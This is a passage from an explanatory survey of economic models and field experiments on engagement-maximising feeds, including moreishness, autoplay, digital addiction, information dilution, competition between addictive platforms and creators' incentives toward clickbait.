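An A/B test, in which the platform randomly gives people different versions of the feed, would show the same 40% increase in average session length for all three changes. More detailed data on session lengths would not always distinguish them. The last two rows have the same p and q, so their session lengths follow the same pattern, and only the unobserved v differs. Swapping p and q also leaves the pattern unchanged, but it can change how much the content is worth to the user. If v is 3, content with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 is worth 16, but with the two values swapped it is worth 1.

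The thriller case also shows why a platform should not simply minimise moreishness. Utility rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, and over that range longer sessions mean happier users. Past p = 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, where the average session is 18.6 items.

### When session length is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is not the content that is best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content, or have a greater span and a lower value per item. If it is no more moreish, its sessions must be longer because its span is greater. A greater span would also make users better off, unless each item was worth less.

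Content with greater span can give a user less value even without a lapse of self-control. Someone who wants to learn how to fix a tap might watch an average of two concise videos (q = 0.5, v = 4) and gain 6, or an average of ten videos in a drawn-out series (q = 0.9, v = 1.3) and gain 3. Because p is zero, they want every video they watch, but a platform that favours long sessions will recommend the series.

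Maximizing session length works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. The paper gives a limit on how much users can lose in this case. If p never exceeds 0.1, every v is within 0.01 of 1.5, and sessions with the best content average 10 items, choosing the longest sessions lowers users' utility by at most 0.37, out of about 5. If every v is instead within 0.1 of 1.5, the limit rises to 2.18, because small differences in value add up over the items in a session. A platform with a narrow range of harmless content could rely on engagement, but most large platforms carry almost every kind of content.

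### Autoplay, breaks and menus

In the model, autoplay raises p because the next item starts before system 2 can intervene. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested this with 76 regular viewers in the United States. By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something. Half of the participants turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and the study compared their viewing records with those of the other half and with the previous six months. Without autoplay, people watched 21 fewer minutes a day, their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, and they took about 24 seconds longer between episodes.

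These results are consistent with a fall in p, but they do not show that the lost minutes were unwanted. Participants had generally felt in control of their time on Netflix before the experiment, and they disagreed about whether the drawbacks of autoplay outweighed its convenience. They also knew their setting, which may have affected how they watched.

Breaks do the opposite of autoplay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and a high span, because it does nothing to satisfy the interest that brought the user to the app. When a platform mixes different kinds of items at random, the feed's p, q and v are the weighted averages of theirs. Suppose that one item in ten is a break that takes as long as a video, with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. In the running example, the effect depends on how moreish the videos are:

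| Moreishness of the videos | Session length without breaks | Session length with breaks | Utility without breaks | Utility with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 11.9 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 13.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 14.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.5, the breaks waste the time of a user who hardly needs them. At 0.8, they help a little. At 0.85, they bring back a user who had quit, so a platform that has made its content too hard to stop watching may gain engagement by interrupting it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a related idea using a different model, in which interest declines during extended use and breaks can help sustain engagement over the long term.

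In practice, interrupting users does not reliably shift control to system 2. In *Scrolling in the Deep*, Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) interrupted the scrolling of 72 people over seven days. Participants responded more slowly when they were at home in a low mood, and they resisted the interruptions less when they were sleepy. TikTok and Instagram rely on a reminder that appears at a single moment. *Can't Stop* (2026) compares this kind of reminder with friction that builds gradually. After 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling, visual or haptic interference begins, and it reaches full strength about three and a half minutes later. In one version, spots gradually cover the screen. The friction in effect lowers p over time while leaving the user free to continue.

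Some apps offer a menu of suggestions instead of a single stream. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but every thumbnail is another chance to catch its attention. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, a menu of three catches it 27% of the time and a menu of ten 65% of the time. A larger menu also gives system 2 better options. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the menu size that produces the longest sessions tends to be larger than the one that is best for users. They also construct an exception, in which a larger menu leaves users better off and watching less because the risk of getting drawn in makes system 2 choosier.

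### How a platform could tell the difference

A platform could ask users after a session whether they were glad they spent the time. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction, the content is probably moreish.

Comparing long and short sessions under the same version of the feed is riskier. In the running example with p = 0.8, a session of 10 items leaves the user 0.3 worse off on average, and a session of 30 items leaves them 4.4 better off. Very long sessions happen mostly when system 2 has stayed interested. An analyst might conclude that users enjoy long sessions and raise p further, but raising it to 5/6 would reduce average utility from 1 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfaction rises with length among the longest sessions whenever span exceeds moreishness. When moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls with length.

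Counting visitors helps as well, because a company that tracks only the average session can mistake a fall in total viewing for an improvement. Suppose one user has an outside option of 1 and another, with more to do in the evenings, has one of 1.2. At p = 0.5, both visit and watch 11 items each. At p = 0.75, the second user quits and the first watches 13. The average session among visitors rises from 11 to 13, while total viewing falls from 22 to 13.

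Both methods have drawbacks. Few users answer surveys, so surveys give the platform far less data than clicks do, and people may take a while to quit.

### How much use is unwanted

Whether this matters depends on how often people keep watching against their own wishes. Some people say they do. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted sessions, one participant said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it." Others realized only afterwards how much time had passed. Interviews like these are evidence that the problem exists, but they do not show how common it is.

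Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate how much more people use apps than they want to, based on a 2020 field experiment with about 2,000 American adults. A phone app recorded participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Randomly chosen participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Of this group, 89% used the limits without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who already used their apps as much as they wanted would have little reason to pay for limits.

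In another part of the experiment, randomly chosen participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The model with fixed p and q leaves out habits, although they change what people want over time.

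Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. For 22% of participants the amount is less than 10 minutes a day, and for 13% it is more than 100.

The 31% is an estimate of the reduction if people had no self-control problems, and it is nearly twice the reduction that the limits achieved. Part of the difference may be because some participants could override their limits immediately or after a short delay. The estimate also depends on the economic model, not just the experiment. The participants were volunteers, and a guided survey helped them set limits that matched their stated ideals, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect. On the other hand, the estimate rises when Allcott and colleagues reweight the sample to resemble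 the American population, and the experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms.

A platform can leave people better off overall even when a large share of their use is unwanted. In the table of sessions above, five unwanted items out of 15 cancelled the user's entire gain. If v were 3 instead of 1.5, the wanted items would be worth 20 and the user's net gain would be 15. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost users $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year in the United States. They cite estimates that individual platforms benefit their users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

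But they also found that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future, which fits poorly with Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In the model, utility never falls below zero, because system 2 foresees the unwanted items and stays away. Suppose a user believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. The user opens the app expecting to gain 4, watches 19 items on average, and ends up with a utility of −4. Experience should correct such mistakes, but until it does, a platform can lengthen sessions well past the point where a sophisticated user would quit.

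### What happens when people leave

Deactivation experiments pay people to stop using a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, which ran before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

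The six-week Facebook group improved by 0.060 standard deviations, relative to the others, on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The Instagram improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small compared with the average of 0.27 for psychological interventions designed to improve people's emotional state.

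This is weak evidence against the model, because people who quit give up wanted as well as unwanted viewing. The experiment therefore measured the net value of the platform, which can be close to zero even when a third of use is unwanted. Participants also moved most of the time they saved by quitting Facebook, and all of the time they saved by quitting Instagram, to other apps on their phones. Their outside option was often another feed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would have felt if they had spent the time with friends or asleep.

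### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Each participant in the deactivation experiment left while most of their friends stayed. The value of leaving may depend on what friends do, and revealed preference can then fail even for people with perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, write a person's utility as u(x, X), where x is 1 if the person uses the platform and 0 if not, and X is the share of other people who use it. They set u(0, 0), the utility when nobody uses it, to zero. A free platform is a trap for someone when

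u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < 0.

The person is better off using the platform than being left out, but would be better off still if nobody used it.

To look for such traps, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that a computer might draw an offer and that their answers would then be binding, so they had reason to answer honestly. They priced three situations: leaving on their own, leaving when the researchers had asked all other participating students at their university to leave too, and having all participating students, themselves included, leave together. The table gives the average results for current users, as reported in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

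| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for this | 60% | 46% |

A study that measured only how much users would need to be paid to quit TikTok while others stayed would have concluded that it was worth $55 to its average user. Within this framework, the figures imply that the average user loses $24 because TikTok exists but would lose $79 by being the only person without it. Among users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of such users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

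This means that W in the model of sessions depends on other people. Suppose that an evening without the app is worth 1 per item when nobody has it, but only 0.8 when all the user's friends are on it. A user with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 will then tolerate a moreishness of up to 0.897 before quitting. At that limit, sessions last 18.75 items and the user is 3.75 worse off than if nobody had the app. A popular platform therefore weakens the threat of leaving, and it may have a reason to do so deliberately. UNSW's *how do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a theoretical study in which platforms can gain by intensifying the competition for followers and likes, because this enlarges the network even though it harms the people in it.

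Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether the students were simply expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones. They repeated the experiment with navigation apps, where fear of missing out is not a reason to use them. Users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

The exact shares are less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the final samples contained 371 and 235 users. People who refused probably valued the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The results also depend on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay to have everyone leave the platform, but only 33% said they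 would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The results seem to support the claim that many students feel trapped, but not that most TikTok users do.

### Whether the reflective self should decide

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, which is a value judgement. People can be wrong, even on reflection, about what is good for them. Someone may plan evenings of serious reading because it sounds admirable, watch comedy clips instead, and have a better time. In the model, the clips are purely a loss of W, because the utility formula omits system 1's enjoyment.

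Counting the enjoyment users get from unwanted items can change the results. Suppose that each unwanted item brings 0.6 of enjoyment that ought to count. At p = 5/6, the five unwanted items then reduce the user's utility by 2 instead of 5, leaving it at 3 instead of zero. If the enjoyment were worth more than 1 per item, greater moreishness would always be good for users, and a platform would be right to maximise session length.

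The best reply is that users make the judgement themselves. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on their phone use without being paid to. Allcott and colleagues count a feature as addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people would choose in advance not to have it even though they use it in the moment. By that test, a good series that people look forward to is engaging, however many hours they spend on it. The test also allows for differences between people. About 42% of the participants had no wish to change how much they used their phones, and optional limits don't affect them.

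This reply still relies on a value judgement, because it gives choices made in advance more authority than choices made in the moment. Regret afterwards gives some support for favouring the earlier choice, since the user's views before and after watching then agree. But people can also regret harmless pleasures because they feel they ought to.

Someone who gives weight to both systems still cannot rely on session length. The user's average session was worth 5 before the three changes that lengthened it from 10 items to 14. If each unwanted item brings 0.6 of enjoyment, the longer session is still worth 7.4 with better content, but only 3.4 with content that is just more moreish. With content that is both more moreish and more enjoyable, it is now worth 6.6 instead of 4.2, which puts it above the original 5.

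## How a platform holds attention, alone and against rivals

The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model lose out because they cannot always stop watching. But *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) shows how a platform can leave users with no net benefit even if they have perfect self-control, understand how the feed works and can stop at any moment. In this model, the platform is the principal and the user is the agent. The user wants information, such as which of two phones to buy, and the platform controls when it arrives.

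### Rationing the answer

In a simplified example, a user must choose between two options that look equally good. The right choice is worth 1, and a guess is right half the time, so learning the answer is worth 0.5 more than guessing. Each period on the platform lowers the user's utility by 0.01. The platform knows the answer, and in each period it shows the answer with probability λ and something useless otherwise.

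The answer takes an average of 1/λ periods to arrive, so a user who waits for it gains 0.5 − 0.01/λ compared with guessing immediately.

| Chance of the answer per period, λ | Average wait in periods | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | User does not start | 0 |

A platform that earns money for each period will choose λ = 0.02, which keeps the user for 50 periods on average. The user always leaves with the right answer, but finding it has cost as much as it was worth. *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024) proves that a single source of information can do this in any decision problem of this kind by setting λ to the cost of a period divided by the value of the information, and that no other strategy attracts more attention.

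Hébert and Zhong call this strategy dilution. The platform sends rare, decisive signals, and between them the user learns nothing useful.

### Why users keep waiting

A user who has waited 49 periods without success is in the same position as at the start, because the answer is still worth 0.5 and still 50 periods away on average, and the time already spent can't be recovered. About 13% of users wait more than 100 periods.

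The platform could instead promise to reveal the answer in the 50th period. This would also lower the user's payoff by 0.5, but the promise isn't credible. A user who had waited 49 periods would be willing to stay for up to 50 more, so the platform would gain by delaying the answer again, and a user who foresaw this would never start waiting.

Dilution works without any promise from the platform if the user sees each period's odds before deciding whether to stay. If the platform cut λ to 0.01 for one period, that period would be worth 0.005 to the user, less than the 0.01 they give up by staying, so they would leave. If it raised λ, it would give away the answer sooner than necessary.

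Hébert and Zhong prove a general version of this result. If users became more certain while they waited, further information would no longer be worth their time and they would leave. If they became less certain, they would value information more, and the platform would be tempted to slow it down. Users' uncertainty therefore has to stay at its initial level until a decisive signal arrives, although their opinion can change. Someone who starts 60% sure that one phone is better might become 60% sure that the other is.

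This result depends on a limit on how fast users can absorb information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, study platforms without this limit and find that uncertainty can fall during the wait. Such a platform might prefer visits of a fixed length if, for example, each extra minute of advertising earned it less than the last. In the illustration, it could raise the accuracy of the user's best guess by one percentage point per period, from 50% to 100%. After 25 periods the guess is right 75% of the time, so the remaining information is worth 0.25 and the platform can't keep the user for more than another 25 periods. It can't take back what the user has learned, so the fixed length is credible without a promise.

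### How the engagement metric changes the content

Because users in Hébert and Zhong's full model absorb information at a limited rate, χ, the platform has to choose how much to tell them as well as when. Write q for a user's beliefs on leaving and q₀ for the beliefs on arrival. û(q) is the expected value of the user's best choice given those beliefs, and κ is the cost of a unit of time. H(q) measures how much information the beliefs contain, and G(q) measures the engagement that earns the platform money. The platform chooses the distribution of q to

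maximise E[G(q) − G(q₀)]

subject to (κ/χ) × E[H(q) − H(q₀)] ≤ E[û(q) − û(q₀)].

The left side of the condition is the value of the time the user gives up to absorb the information, and the right side is the value of the information to the user. The two are equal at the platform's optimum, so the user gains nothing overall.

In one of their examples, a right choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of time subtracts 2. They measure information with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The table compares what users would choose for themselves with what two kinds of platform would provide.

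| Who chooses the information | Chance that the user's final choice is right | Average time spent | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 73% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| A platform that profits from all attention | 92% | 0.42 | 0 |
| A platform that profits only from attention to irrelevant content | 73% | 0.23 | 0 |

A platform that profits from all attention provides only relevant content, because users will put up with more of it. The platform takes them much deeper into the subject than they would choose to go. Hébert and Zhong compare this to a "rabbit hole" and call the resulting beliefs extreme. In their model, "extreme" means confident, and the confidence is justified, so the model does not explain how a feed could mislead people.

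If the platform earns money only from sponsored posts, users get exactly the relevant information they would have chosen. The platform mixes this information with sponsored content, which users cannot distinguish from it in advance and which takes up slightly more than half of their time. A change of metric can therefore alter what people see without making them better off.

The earlier version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong's *Engagement Maximization* (2022), defined engagement as users' total attention. It mainly concluded that maximising engagement leaves users no better off than if they had gathered no information, and makes their beliefs more extreme. The 2026 version still finds that users gain nothing, but it separates the platform's metric from users' capacity to absorb information. It therefore emphasises dilution, as well as the metric's effect on content and the fact that commitment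 is unnecessary.

### When users keep some of the gain

Dilution works only if the platform can deliver information in large pieces, because a decisive signal takes users past the point at which they would have stopped. If beliefs could change only gradually and there were two possible answers, users in the example would leave as soon as they were 73% sure. The platform could then do no better than the plan users would choose for themselves, and users would keep the whole gain of 0.24.

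To take a user's whole gain, the platform also has to know exactly what that user wants. Suppose the answer in the simplified illustration is worth 0.5 to one user and 0.3 to another, and the platform can't tell them apart. With λ = 0.02, only the first user stays, for 50 periods on average. With λ = 1/30, both stay for 30 periods on average, or 60 in total. The platform therefore prefers the faster rate, and the first user keeps a gain of 0.2. With better personal data, the platform could take that gain too.

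Another assumption is that the platform has no rivals. If two sources have the answer, each has to offer it at once or lose the user to the other. The user then learns it in one visit and keeps 0.49.

But rivals rarely have identical information. Knoepfle shows that when sources' information overlaps, each can claim attention worth only what it adds to the others' information. Suppose a user wants to forecast something, and the expected loss from error is 1 without any information. Information from one site would reduce the loss to 1/2, and adding information from a second, equally accurate site would reduce it to 1/3. Each site adds 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 to the other, so the user gives up attention worth 1/3 in total for information worth 2/3, a net gain of 1/3. If the sites merge, the new owner can claim attention worth the full 2/3, leaving the user with no net gain.

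Rivalry can also fail completely. Suppose two sites each know the result of a different coin toss, and a user wants to know whether the results match. Neither result is useful alone. Once the first site has revealed its result, the second can demand as much attention as the answer is worth to the user. The user foresees this and visits neither site.

### Competition between addictive services

In Knoepfle's model, rivals compete by providing information faster. In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), they can compete by making their services harder to put down. Each platform chooses a level of addictiveness, d. Users see these levels, decide which services to join, and then divide their attention among the ones they joined. Addictiveness makes a service less valuable to join, but makes each extra minute on it more valuable once someone has joined.

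These effects seem to conflict, but habits can produce both. If past use raises what people need in order to feel satisfied, they are worse off overall and also have more reason to continue. In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, a user who gives a service an amount of attention a gains

1 − e^−(a − d)

and every unit of attention costs 0.5. The first d units only bring the user back to zero.

The table applies this formula to a user with little attention to spare (0.5 units) and one with more (1.5). It also covers a company that offers its two services only as a bundle.

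| Attention available | Services | Addictiveness, d | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | Two rivals | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | Two with one owner | 0 | 0.192 |
| 1.5 | One | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Two rivals | 0.262 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 | Two with one owner | 0.057 | 0.250 |

When attention is scarce, a single platform receives all 0.5 units of it without being addictive. With two rivals, each can take time from the other by becoming slightly more addictive. Both do so until the user is close to dropping one of them. Each still gets half of the user's attention, so neither gains, and the user is worse off.

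When attention is more plentiful, a single platform has a reason to become more addictive, because this increases total use, and it stops only when the user is about to leave. Competition restrains it somewhat, because the user can drop one service and spend more time on the other. In this example, though, users do better still if one company owns both services, because the owner can attract all 1.5 units of attention with little addictiveness and has no reason to draw time from one service to the other.

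The result for scarce attention relies on a tie-breaking assumption. With 0.5 units available, a single platform earns the same at any level of addictiveness from 0 to 0.212, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it chooses zero. If it chose 0.212, the user would gain nothing and competition would help. The assumption is unnecessary if making a service more addictive costs money. When these costs are high enough, rivals choose more addictiveness than a joint owner would, however much attention is available, and they could all earn more by agreeing on a limit.

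### Usage limits and subscriptions

A limit on total use can reduce addictiveness because it leaves platforms less extra time to gain. Suppose a regulator limits the user with 1.5 units of attention to 0.69 units, the amount they would spend on a single service with no addictiveness. A single platform then lowers its addictiveness, d, from 0.307 to zero, and the user's gain rises from zero to 0.153. Two rivals lower d from 0.262 to 0.090, and the user's gain rises from 0.023 to 0.107.

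A limit on total time can't eliminate addictiveness, because rivals still compete for shares of the permitted time, but a separate limit for each service can. If the user may spend up to 0.69 units on each, neither rival can gain by becoming more addictive, and the user's gain rises to 0.307. To set these limits, a regulator would need to know how long people would use a harmless version of each service, which is hard to measure.

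People can't get this benefit by setting their own limits. One person's limit won't change how a platform designs its service, so in the model everyone chooses the highest limit available. A voluntary limit can still help someone with poor self-control, but that is a separate benefit.

A company that earns only a fixed subscription gains nothing from extra use, so it has no reason to make its service addictive. Users may still be worse off than with free services. With 0.5 units of attention, two rival subscription services would have no addictiveness and charge 0.049 each, leaving the user with 0.095, compared with 0.112 from free services. A single subscription service would charge 0.143 and leave the user with nothing.

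The free services do better because a user who drops one can spend the time on the other. Extra time is worth more on an addictive service, so the user loses less by dropping one service for the other, and each platform must offer more to keep the user. The comparison covers only services funded entirely by advertising or entirely by subscriptions. A service that charges a fee and also sells advertising would still have a reason to lengthen sessions.

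### Markets with some naive users

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) adds users who ignore the harm a service does to them, and gives one platform an advantage over its rival, such as better data. Each platform chooses how much harmful but engaging content to show.

In a made-up example, a platform whose feed contains a share h of harmful content keeps each user for 1 + 2h hours. Users gain 0.5 − h on the large platform and 0.3 − h on its smaller rival. Rational users choose whichever platform is better for them, or neither if both would harm them. Naive users always choose the large platform. The table shows the results.

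| Share of users who are rational | Harmful content on the large platform, alone | Average user gain, alone | Harmful content on the large platform, with a rival | Average user gain, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | −0.40 | 100% | −0.40 |
| 45% | 50% | 0 | Usually 100% | −0.18 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 20% | 0.30 |

When few users are rational, the large platform concentrates on the naive ones. The rational users go to the rival. Because they have no good alternative, the rival shows them enough harmful content to cancel out any benefit they get from using it. Improving the rival would not help them, since it would then show more harmful content.

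When 45% of users are rational, competition makes users worse off on average. Without a rival, the large platform can keep the rational users with a feed that is half harmful content. With a rival, it would have to offer them a better feed, and it usually lets them go because keeping them would lose too much viewing time. When 70% of users are rational, there are too many to give up, so the large platform cuts harmful content to 20%. But this also attracts every user, leaving the rival with none.

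Warnings about harmful content may therefore work best when combined with measures that help smaller platforms. Warnings alone could make the dominant platform safer but also increase its dominance, and helping its rivals may achieve nothing if most users ignore the harm.

### Evidence about which users are real

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people offered usage limits used them, and participants underestimated their future app use. We would not expect either from rational users, so both findings favour models with impulsive users.

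Other evidence suggests that platforms do not take everything their users gain. If they did, people would leave for a very small payment, but the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted far more to give up TikTok on their own. Users on the verge of leaving would also react strongly to more advertising, but *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) finds that users respond little to it. This may be because some users are far from leaving and others don't notice the extra ads.

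Whether attention is scarce in Ichihashi and Kim's sense is also an empirical question. People who were paid to give up Instagram shifted to other apps, which is consistent with platforms dividing a fixed total of attention. A more direct test would make one app more addictive and check whether people's total time on apps rose or they only moved time from other apps.

Platforms could also study how sessions end. In the dilution model, users leave as soon as they find what they came for, but impulsive users often continue after they have had enough. A platform could ask a random sample of people partway through a session whether they had found what they wanted, and record how long they stayed. The answers would be less useful for people who open an app without looking for anything in particular.

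## Creators who compete to be recommended

The platforms in these models decide how addictive or harmful their content is, but on most feeds creators make the content and adapt it to whatever the recommender favours. Researchers study this adaptation as a game in which the platform fixes a ranking rule and each creator chooses what to make. They look for an equilibrium, where no creator would gain by changing only their own content.

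### Competing on quality

In the simplest models, called exposure games, creators care only about how many people see their work. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (2018) is an early example, in which creators choose items from a fixed catalogue. Later models let creators choose any level of quality. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), for example, content of quality q costs q^β to make and earns its creator 1 each time the platform recommends it.

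Suppose that β = 1 and that the platform recommends the better of two creators' posts to one user. No pair of fixed quality levels is stable. If both posts have a quality of 0.5, each wins half the time, and either creator could win every time by raising quality to 0.51. They would keep raising quality until one gave up. The other could then win with hardly any effort, and the competition would start again.

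The equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that creators choose quality at random, and here every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A post of quality q beats the rival's with probability q and costs q, so every choice earns zero on average and neither creator can do better. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) justifies this kind of equilibrium on the grounds that news and sports clips go out of date quickly, so creators can experiment from one post to the next.

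| Creators | Average quality of a post | Average quality of the recommended post |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

With more rivals, each creator is less likely to win and usually invests less. Even the best of ten posts is worse, on average, than the better of two. In every row, the creators together spend 1 on average, the full value of the recommendation to them.

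Newcomers have little reason to join such a market. If two creators are already competing, a third with a post of quality 0.6 has a 36% chance of beating both, but making the post costs 0.6. Zhu and colleagues prove that under a broad class of ranking rules with a fixed total reward, a newcomer with the same costs cannot profit by entering. They argue that this barrier protects quality, because unlimited entry would eventually drive average quality to zero.

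The ranking rule affects what creators make as well as what users see. Suppose the platform picks at random from the best two of three posts. In the equilibrium Zhu and colleagues work out, no creator makes a post of quality above 0.5. The user gets an average of 0.4, compared with 0.6 if the platform always recommends the best post.

### Why creators specialise

Creators also choose their subject. Suppose that 60 viewers watch only cooking videos and 40 watch only football, and that two creators each pick one subject. If both choose cooking, they get 30 viewers each, so either could get more by switching to football, which has 40. If the split is instead 70 to 30, both choose cooking and get 35 each, and the football fans have nothing to watch.

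Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt's *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) models a game in which each creator chooses both a genre and a level of quality. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2026), Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues note that creators in that game do not always specialise when users have similar tastes.

Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, assume instead that creators want engagement, and not just exposure. Let x measure how well a creator's content fits a user's tastes, and let S be the sum of the rivals' fits. If the platform recommends content in proportion to its fit, the creator expects to earn

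x/(x + S) × x = x²/(x + S).

A good fit with a user raises both a creator's chance of being recommended and the engagement that follows. Creators therefore do better to suit some users very well than to suit everyone moderately.

For example, one user's tastes are 90% comedy and 10% science, and another's are the reverse. A rival makes an even mixture and has a fit of 0.5 with both. A creator who also makes an even mixture earns 0.25 from each user, or 0.5 in total. A creator who makes only comedy earns 0.579 from the first user and 0.017 from the second, or 0.595 in total.

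Acharya and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium each creator concentrates on a single feature that the recommender infers from data, which may not match a genre that viewers would name. Different creators may still choose the same feature. In simulations with synthetic data and with real data on films, music and clothing rental, creators made more similar content when the recommender chose more randomly, and both users and creators were worse off. Platforms use some randomness to learn about unfamiliar content, and these results suggest that doing so can reduce variety.

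How a platform estimates tastes may matter too. Engineers often use regularisation, which makes estimates less noisy but introduces some bias. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) finds, in a model with popular and niche content, that platforms should generally use less regularisation when creators respond to recommendations than when content is fixed.

### Quality and tricks in the same post

The platform in the basic exposure game rewards only what users value. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who can also attract engagement with gaming tricks, such as misleading headlines or deliberate provocation. The earlier multitask example had the same two ingredients, but its creator had no rivals and its users could not refuse bad content. In this game they can. It has four stages:

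1. Each creator chooses the quality, q, and the amount of tricks, b, in one piece of content, and pays to make it.
2. A user arrives, with a tolerance for tricks, t. Creators know how common each level of tolerance is, but not who will arrive.
3. The platform knows the user's tolerance. It sets aside anything the user would refuse and recommends the remaining content with the highest score.
4. The user consumes the content if it is at least as good as doing something else, which is worth 0.

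A creator earns 1 for winning the user, so the expected payoff is the probability of winning minus the cost of production. The creator bears that cost even if nobody sees the result.

The model allows many formulas for costs and engagement, but tricks must always be a cheaper way than quality to gain engagement from a user who stays. One of the paper's running examples is a simplified Twitter that counts all retweets equally, whether people are sharing a good post or complaining about an offensive one:

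engagement = q + b

cost = q + γb

user's gain = q − b/t + a

Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It lies between 0 and 1 because adding an inflammatory phrase takes less work than checking facts. The constant a is the value to the user of a post made with no effort.

Sessions in Kleinberg and colleagues' model have almost the same form. Wanted items after the first count as quality, and unwanted items count as tricks. The user in the running example, with v = 1.5 and W = 1, has a tolerance of 0.5 and a = 1. In that model the platform chose how moreish its feed was, whereas here competition among creators determines it.

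### Why better posts contain more tricks

Suppose two creators compete for this user, with t = 0.5 and a = 1, and tricks cost half as much as quality (γ = 0.5). A creator wants a post with an engagement of 1.1. Using quality alone would cost 1.1, which is more than the user is worth. The creator can replace some quality with tricks, but the user's gain is q − 2b + 1, and the user refuses the post if this is negative. The cheapest post the user will accept has q = 0.4 and b = 0.7, which costs 0.75 and leaves the user with a gain of zero.

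Any creator who aims for an engagement above 0.5 makes the same calculation, so all such posts satisfy b = (q + 1)/2. Better posts contain more tricks because users will put up with more of them when the quality is higher. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and tricks are not free, then of any two pieces of content that can appear in equilibrium, the one with more tricks has at least as much quality. If tolerances differ, each level of tolerance has its own curve relating tricks to quality, and the pattern may not hold across all content.

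As in the exposure game, creators choose at random and a post's chance of winning equals its cost. In the example, a quarter of posts have no quality and use tricks of up to b = 0.5. The rest lie on the line up to q = 0.6 and b = 0.8, where a post costs 1 and a creator has nothing more to gain.

This reasoning assumes that users can judge a post before they consume it. That is hard to reconcile with clickbait, which works by misleading people. In the paper's YouTube example, "refusing" content means leaving the platform because of it. This is more realistic, but it requires people to leave promptly.

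### What users receive

The table compares three ranking rules for the same two creators and the same user. All figures are averages for the recommended post.
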